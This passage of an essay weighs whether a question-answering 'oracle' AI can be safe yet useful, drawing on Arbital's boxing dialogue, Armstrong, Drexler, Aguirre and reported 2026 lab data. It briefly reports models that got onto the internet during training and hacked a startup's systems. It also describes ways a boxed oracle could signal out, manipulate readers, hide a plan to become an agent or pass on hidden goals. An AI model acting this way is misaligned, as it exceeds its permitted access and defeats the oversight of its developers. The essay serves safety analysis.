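Suppose a city asks an AI which night to close a bridge for repairs. To foresee any harm, the system needs to know about ambulance routes, a football match that evening and the level of the river. Fornasiere and colleagues give similarly varied examples of what a guardrail might have to judge, including whether running some source code would create a security risk and whether steering left would avoid hitting a child. This suggests an argument from harm:

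1. A system safe enough to trust must judge whether its answers would lead to harm.
2. Harm can come about through chemistry, software, money, persuasion or almost anything else.
3. The system therefore needs accurate knowledge of most of the world.
4. A system with that knowledge can answer most questions usefully.

The variety of possible harms makes broad knowledge necessary for safety only if the system isn't allowed to refuse questions. A guardrail that understood only lung disease and blocked everything else might let through 50 out of 1,000 questions from the public. It would be quite safe but nearly useless. To let through 900 at the same level of risk, it would have to understand the ways all 900 could lead to harm. A system therefore needs broad knowledge to be safe while answering most questions, which is a stronger requirement than safety alone.

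The last premise is mostly right. A system that can judge harm accurately in every field is already valuable, because it can identify which of the chemist's ten compounds are likely to be toxic. But it might not be able to predict which of them would work, just as a restaurant inspector can recognise a dangerous kitchen without being able to cook. The guardrail would have to judge benefits too only if people counted a missed cure as a harm, and it would then need to have as much knowledge as the system it guards.

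I think this is the best of the three arguments because it connects safety with usefulness through something both require. Unlike the argument from reliability, it doesn't assume its conclusion. It also doesn't depend on a complete theory of human values.

### Every question, from anyone

All three arguments are much stronger for a system that must be safe for every question anyone might ask than for one that must be safe only within a fixed use. The number of questions alone makes a large difference. Suppose one answer in a million leads to serious harm. A laboratory that asks ten questions a day would expect one harmful answer in about 270 years, while a public service that handles 100 million questions a day would expect 100 a day. A public service also has some users who are looking for harmful answers.

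| System | Safe within a fixed use? | Safe for every question from anyone? | Broadly useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched-off computer | Yes | Yes, because it never answers | No |
| Pocket calculator | Yes | Yes, because it handles only sums | No |
| Compound ranker in one laboratory | Yes, if chemists test its choices | No, because someone could use it to rank poisons | No |
| Oracle that answers nearly everything informatively and harmlessly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

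Only the last row supports the claim, because of the words "answers nearly everything". When a system has a fixed use, its users provide much of the safety. The chemists know what they asked, test the results and don't intend to poison anyone, so their system needs neither broad knowledge nor an understanding of human values.

Making a system safe for the public can also reduce its usefulness. Fornasiere and colleagues think two restrictions might be enough for a safe public version of the Scientist AI, though they also want access restricted and regulated. Users could ask questions only in the form that the training data reserves for facts, and they couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents. The second restriction is meant to stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Read literally, it would stop a doctor from asking what an experienced oncologist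 would do for a patient. It would also cause trouble for one of the proposal's own example questions, whether a policy will cut carbon emissions, because the answer depends on how people and companies respond.

### How Alice's oracle shrank

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue about how much usefulness an oracle has to give up to become safe. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI safety.) Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding problems, and she keeps adding restrictions:

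1. Bob objects that the AI is only as safe as its designers' ability to give it the goal of answering and nothing else. Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for answers.
2. Bob suggests that the AI could vary the currents in its own circuits to send other radio signals. Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware.
3. Bob points out that it could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice won't tell it about people, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code.
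4. Alice cuts each answer to a few bits and fixes when it arrives, so that a delay can't carry a message. She would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that an AI with bad goals could pick the policy that helps a later hostile AI.
5. Alice finally asks only for proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs must follow from Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a set of axioms that supports nearly all ordinary mathematics. A verifier checks each proof, outputs 1 or 0, and is then destroyed with thermite.

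Bob agrees that the final version might work, but calls it useless. This is a problem for the argument from human values, because Bob accepts a superhuman oracle as safe even though nobody has given it any values.

Alice protests that they could ask the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. She thinks the oracle could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers that such progress wouldn't save the world. Most of the work at MIRI, an AI safety institute, is thinking up the right theorems to prove, so he estimates that the oracle would have put its field ahead by only a week or a month. When Alice suggests letting the oracle propose theorems about AI design, Bob worries that it could hide a trap in them.

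The one-bit limit restricts the oracle less than it seems to. A commenter notes that the oracle is equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Another points out that people can recover a full solution through yes-or-no questions. They could ask whether a proof of a certain length starts with 0, then whether one starts with 00, and so on. An answer of 1 means that the verifier has checked a valid proof, but an answer of 0 only means that it didn't receive one. If one proof starts with 0 and another with 1, an oracle with bad goals could withhold the first and steer people to the second.

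The open problem behind the dialogue, which LessWrong calls relevant limited AI, is to find an AI restricted enough to be much safer but still able to perform a task that would help prevent catastrophe. Building only provability oracles doesn't solve it, because humanity can't coordinate to build just one kind of AI indefinitely, and the oracle has no obvious use in stopping people from building other kinds.

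"Relevant" is a demanding standard. An oracle that found treatments for a hundred diseases would be useful to almost everyone, but it would fail Bob's test unless it also reduced the danger from other AIs. The dialogue therefore gives good reason to doubt that a safe system will save the world, but much less reason to think that safe systems are useless. LawZero's guardrail, a limited AI that would supervise agents, could be relevant if the companies with the most dangerous agents used it.

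### What machine-checked proofs were worth in 2026

In 2026 mathematicians got something close to Alice's oracle. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems or groups of problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt, which is much like asking an oracle a question.

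Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that about 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the unchecked manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects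 most of the results to prove correct or fixable but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The best-known result was a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, while the manuscripts claimed only that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, in a second version, 11/12. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weak one. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 version was correct. He and others were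 still reviewing it.

Then Alice's own example came true. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib is a shared library of formal mathematics.) The checks resembled Alice's final design:

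- Mathlib already contained the statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same one.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export.
- The checkers worked on inert data, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

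Nobody had to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. The proof also settled the weak version from October, since a function whose non-trivial zeros all have real part 1/2 has none with real part above 7/8. The weak version therefore holds if Alpöge's proof is correct, even if reviewers eventually find a mistake in OpenAI's manuscripts.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the hypothesis is true. A bare 1 from Alice's verifier would have turned all those conditional results into theorems. Bob's claim of uselessness was therefore wrong about mathematics, but his narrower point, that nobody has a plan for using such an oracle to prevent an AI catastrophe, still holds.

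A checker also makes an unreliable system worth using. If only 10 of a system's 100 proofs are valid, the checker picks out those 10 and people can ignore the rest.

But a checker guarantees only the statement it was given, which may not be the statement people care about. When OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics, Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code established a weak kind of existence that the official problem description expressly excludes. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but others can check his objection against the wording of the problem. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, had a milder mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen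 of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution.

The Riemann proof avoided this problem because people had written down the theorem beforehand, as Alice required. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model itself had thought up some of the problems in the October release, and OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about it.

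Checking a proof also doesn't explain it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks of the Riemann proof and found no error. His attempt at a readable account, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. Mathematicians who want new methods, and not only to know that the theorem is true, have to wait for accounts like this.

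### Useful systems that aren't safe

The converse claim, that an unsafe system isn't useful, has some merit because people often stop using a system that behaves dangerously. After one of its models got onto the internet during training in September 2026, OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, so nobody will benefit from the abilities it might have gained.

Yet the Riemann proof would be just as valid if it had come from a dangerous system. Understanding AI quotes Yudkowsky comparing the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. He may be right that the ability behind the proof is dangerous, but mathematicians can still use the theorem.

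Programs that find security flaws are both useful and dangerous because defenders and attackers want the same list of flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its most advanced models to find flaws in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck had counted 5,276 validated flaws in the project's public register by early November. Software maintainers had publicly fixed only 217 of them, about 4%.

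One likely reason is that no program can check a reported flaw as dependably as Lean checks a proof. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and analysed 34 of them. Nineteen weren't security flaws, and he had to spend time on each to find that out.

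## Whether an intelligence explosion would undo the restriction

P4 also requires the restriction to answering to survive growth in ability. The classic reason to doubt this comes from the computer scientist I. J. Good. In a sentence from 1965 that Krakovna (2015) quotes in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could produce machines better than itself, which would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion". By "ultraintelligent" he meant far better than any person at every intellectual activity. His argument needs four premises:

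1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better one than people can, and the better one can do the same.
4. Each new design comes soon enough, and improves enough on the last, to keep the process going.

The last premise, which Good's sentence leaves out, is the least certain. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. Then even an endless series of redesigns would take only 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. But if the easy improvements come first and each redesign takes 10% longer than the last, the first ten would take about 16 years.

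None of these premises refers to goals. A predictor that estimates which of ten training methods will give the lowest error helps improve AI just as the chemist's predictor helps improve medicine. "AI improves AI" describes the subject of the work without specifying why the system does it.

The restriction could also fail without an explosion. Krakovna would have considered general AI a threat to humanity's survival even if she had known an intelligence explosion was impossible, because companies and governments have strong reasons to build the most powerful AI they can, and institutions may respond too slowly to changes that take months or years. An explosion would give institutions even less time to respond.

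### An oracle that improves itself

An oracle might rewrite its own code to answer better. Suppose a question would take it *T* hours, and an improvement that makes it *s* times as fast takes *c* hours to develop. Improving first saves time if

*c* + *T*/*s* < *T*

With *c* = 3 and *s* = 2, self-improvement shortens a ten-hour question to eight hours but lengthens a four-hour question to five. An oracle that aims only to answer the current question quickly would therefore have a reason to improve itself if the question is long enough, and would lose that reason once it had answered. If it aims for accuracy on every future question, *T* has no limit, so nearly every improvement is worth making. Only this open-ended accuracy goal gives an oracle a reason to keep improving itself indefinitely.

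A single rewrite could still do damage. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* imagines a machine with one module for type-A problems and another for type-B problems. When its owner asks it to solve a type-A problem as cheaply as possible, it sells the type-B module on eBay. By the same reasoning, a system told to answer quickly might remove a harm check that slowed it down.

Developers can prevent an intelligence explosion from undoing the restriction by not letting the answering system change itself. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that software, unlike people, can separate learning from competence. Each released version can be a fixed program, and the rewards that shaped it in training play no part when it runs. Such a system might still describe a better version of itself, but people would have to build it.

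### Asking an oracle for its successor

The owner of an oracle could ask it how to build a stronger one. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that the best plan for almost any goal would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, because the AI is the most effective resource its owner has. This plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The change might not be explicit in the plan, which could copy the AI's software into an agent's design, create an agent as a side effect of a complicated project, or lead people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

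Armstrong concludes that a tool would be "motivated" to get people to turn it into an agent, and that it might hide this part of its plan. But his argument only shows that a program that ranks plans by their results would put such a plan near the top. To hide the plan, the program would also need a preference about what people choose.

Drexler suggests a way to avoid creating that preference. For illustration, suppose a plan would be worth 100 points if people followed it and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that they will. If designers score the adviser on what actually happens, its expected score is 20, and it could raise that to 80 with a misleading pitch that makes people 80% likely to follow the plan. If they score it on what would happen if people followed the plan, its expected score is 100 whether or not it persuades them. This removes the reward for manipulation, but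 a plan to build an agent would still rank highly on its merits.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would be disobeying if it created another agent to carry on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. The commenter replied that Google Maps doesn't give someone the route to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps can only combine roads, while a broadly useful oracle could put almost anything in a plan. Armstrong said he could show the effect in a toy situation, but finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

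Another commenter asked what would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This has turned out to be the more practical worry, since companies have let language models run in loops, use tools and control computers without an oracle advising them to.

An owner who insists on a successor that only answers questions faces P3 again with every generation. Suppose each new system has a 2% chance of introducing a hidden goal that tests miss and later systems inherit. The chance that at least one of *n* generations introduces such a goal is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for 10 generations and 45% for 30. An intelligence explosion could fit 30 generations into the time people now have to examine two or three. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises a similar concern, that rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as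 models build their successors. The chance per generation would fall if each honest oracle helped people find faults in the next, but it would rise if new designs became harder to understand faster than the tests improved.

### Research by many bounded services

Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, has no single system that improves itself. He observes that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training methods, creating benchmarks, searching for network structures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. Separate systems could automate them one by one, each benefiting from what the others produced. Progress could then become extremely fast even though every system had only a bounded task. This research could produce agents but wouldn't need them.

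Drexler applies the same approach to medicine. Soares had described a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer, might steal resources and kidnap people for experiments. In Drexler's version, different systems would model cells, plan experiments and compare proposals, while people kept control of funding, tests on living subjects and treatment.

He distinguishes three roles for people. Participants work inside the research loop and can slow it down. Guides set its objectives and judge its results, and monitors watch what it produces and what resources it uses. He argues that since guides and monitors work outside the loop, research could run at full speed without losing human oversight.

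Bounded parts can form a system with a goal that none of them has, as with the scaffold that kept a website running. Drexler replies that a system of many agents differs in structure from a single agent, but says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study. He also expects that human organisations using these services will themselves seek resources and power. Drexler accepts that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent quickly, but thinks a well-prepared world with superintelligent security services could withstand such agents, though the defences would have to be in place first.

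AI companies have so far organised research differently from the way Drexler imagined. Anthropic divides the work into separate jobs, much as he proposed, but gives them to copies of general-purpose Claude models instead of a variety of specialised systems. The copies write code, run experiments and review other code. If training gave one of these models a hidden goal, all its copies would share it.

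Anthropic's figures also show that monitoring from outside the loop can keep up with fast research, as Drexler predicted, though almost all of this oversight depends on AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

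### Can the owner of an oracle keep up?

Under an answer-only rule, people have to carry out the AI's answers. By Amdahl's law, if their work takes up a share *h* of the time in each research cycle and never gets faster, research can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/*h*.

Suppose a cycle takes 20 days, with two days for people to read proposals and start experiments and 18 for everything else. Here *h* is 10%. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the cycle takes 3.8 days. Even if the rest takes no time, the cycle takes two days, so research can't go more than ten times faster.

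| Share of the cycle that people handle | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a tenfold speed-up, a decade of research would still take only a year, so restricting AI to answering questions doesn't rule out something like an intelligence explosion. But a rival whose agents needed no human handling could be more than ten times faster than that if nothing else slowed the work.

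Experiments would probably also limit the pace of research, because they need computers. Suppose experiments take 30% of the original cycle and neither owner can shorten them. The owner of agents can then go at most 1/0.3 = 3.3 times faster. The owner of an oracle, who also needs 10% for handling, can go at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster. After three years at these speeds, the owner of agents has made ten years of progress and the owner of the oracle seven and a half. Anthropic expects that if AI research became fully automated, its pace would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently. If the supply of computing power is the main limit, the oracle's owner falls behind much more slowly than the table suggests.

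The owner of an oracle can also reduce *h* by letting fixed programs run tests in a closed container and requiring human approval only for large training runs and new models. Owners of agents still need people for some of the work. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

### How much AI was speeding up AI research in late 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity better than quality.

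Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed in September with a new index that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

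OpenAI also published an update on automating research in early September. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company said in the update that it had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards building an AI researcher by March 2028.

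These are companies' reports about themselves, and outsiders have found fault with at least one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

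By August, Anthropic had set itself a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

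Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Its best guess, 80,000 Hours reports, was that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress, though people still controlled the research.

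Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already passed its threshold. She notes that the company said in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

This is the best outside evidence so far, but nobody else can fully check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its publication could help other developers move faster. The measured speed-up also depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but says the data from public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

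Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right and research moved only 1.9 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that about 48% of the original research cycle didn't speed up at all. The comparison is rough because the 1.9 is measured against 2025, when AI already helped with some of the work. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic acknowledges.

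### What these agents show about oracles

The systems that produced this speed-up are agents that run code, test it and hand work to other agents, so their success doesn't show that a system restricted to answering questions could have done as much. Some evidence suggests it couldn't. Anthropic says the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, even though chatbots could already suggest code by the end of that period. The amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of leaving engineers to copy and paste it. Claude's abilities also improved that year, which may explain some of the rise, but the pattern suggests that acting on a chatbot's answers takes up a large share of programming work.

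Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring an oracle, because the models only had to give advice. Researchers took 129 moments from real work sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed a model the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The exact scores deserve some caution because the judge was also Claude, but the results suggest that answers alone can sometimes help people choose the direction of research.

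The agents' work also doesn't show that fast AI research requires open-ended goals. In another Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. They designed all the experiments themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' task was bounded, because people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

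For now, an oracle's owner might not fall far behind. If AI has made research twice as fast, a research cycle takes half its original time. If an answer-only rule added a tenth of the original time for handling the answers, the speed-up would fall from 2 to about 1.7. If it added half, the speed-up would disappear. Nobody has measured how much time the rule would add.

### "Somebody else will build agents anyway"

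Even if one company restricts its AI to answering questions, another can build agents. Critics of oracles consider this a flaw in the design, because it leaves the world exposed to dangerous agents. Defenders answer that any safe system could face a faster and less careful rival. A company that built a safe agent would also lose time testing it while others went ahead.

The defenders are right that the problem is mainly coordination, but the design affects how hard coordination will be. An owner who gives up a quarter of the possible speed, as in the example where experiments limit progress, has much less reason to break an agreement than one who gives up nine-tenths.

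The argument that others will build agents also depends on the assumption that whoever builds them will benefit. The physicist Aguirre (2025) disputes this in *Keep the Future Human*, arguing that highly autonomous, general and intelligent AI would take power instead of giving it to its owners, so winning the race would not benefit them. If governments believed him, they would have a selfish reason to stop, but a government that thought it could control such a system would still want to be first.

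Aguirre proposes that people build tools instead, including "passive 'oracles'", and that governments make the alternative difficult:

- Developers would report the computing used to train and run large models.
- Governments would cap the computing behind any model's output, starting at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ a second.
- Developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. A system that was weak, narrow or passive could qualify for ordinary liability.
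- Regulators would license the most capable systems only after developers had shown that they were safe.

He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to find, and that it may be hard to create a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests, among other things, building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. That would make them less useful, since they would avoid the chemist's question about which compound to test.

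Aguirre thinks countries could check each other's compliance, because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Anthropic disagrees, saying that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that anyone who secretly continued training during a pause could take the lead. Anthropic would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

A cap on computing would also weaken as software improved. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations now would need about 6 × 10²⁵ in three years. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, the same drop would take only 18 months. Aguirre expects that governments might have to lower the cap or regulate systems by their risks and abilities instead. METR's finding makes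 this more urgent because it suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in computing.

Bengio's approach lets people keep using agents, with a predictor checking the actions they propose. Anthropic's monitor already does a similar job and usually takes only seconds, so a company can use such a check without losing much speed. But someone who wants an unsupervised agent can leave the predictor out, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues also call for laws and treaties. During an intelligence explosion, the predictor would also have to improve fast enough to interpret the newest agents' plans, which would take a lot of computing power. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety work.
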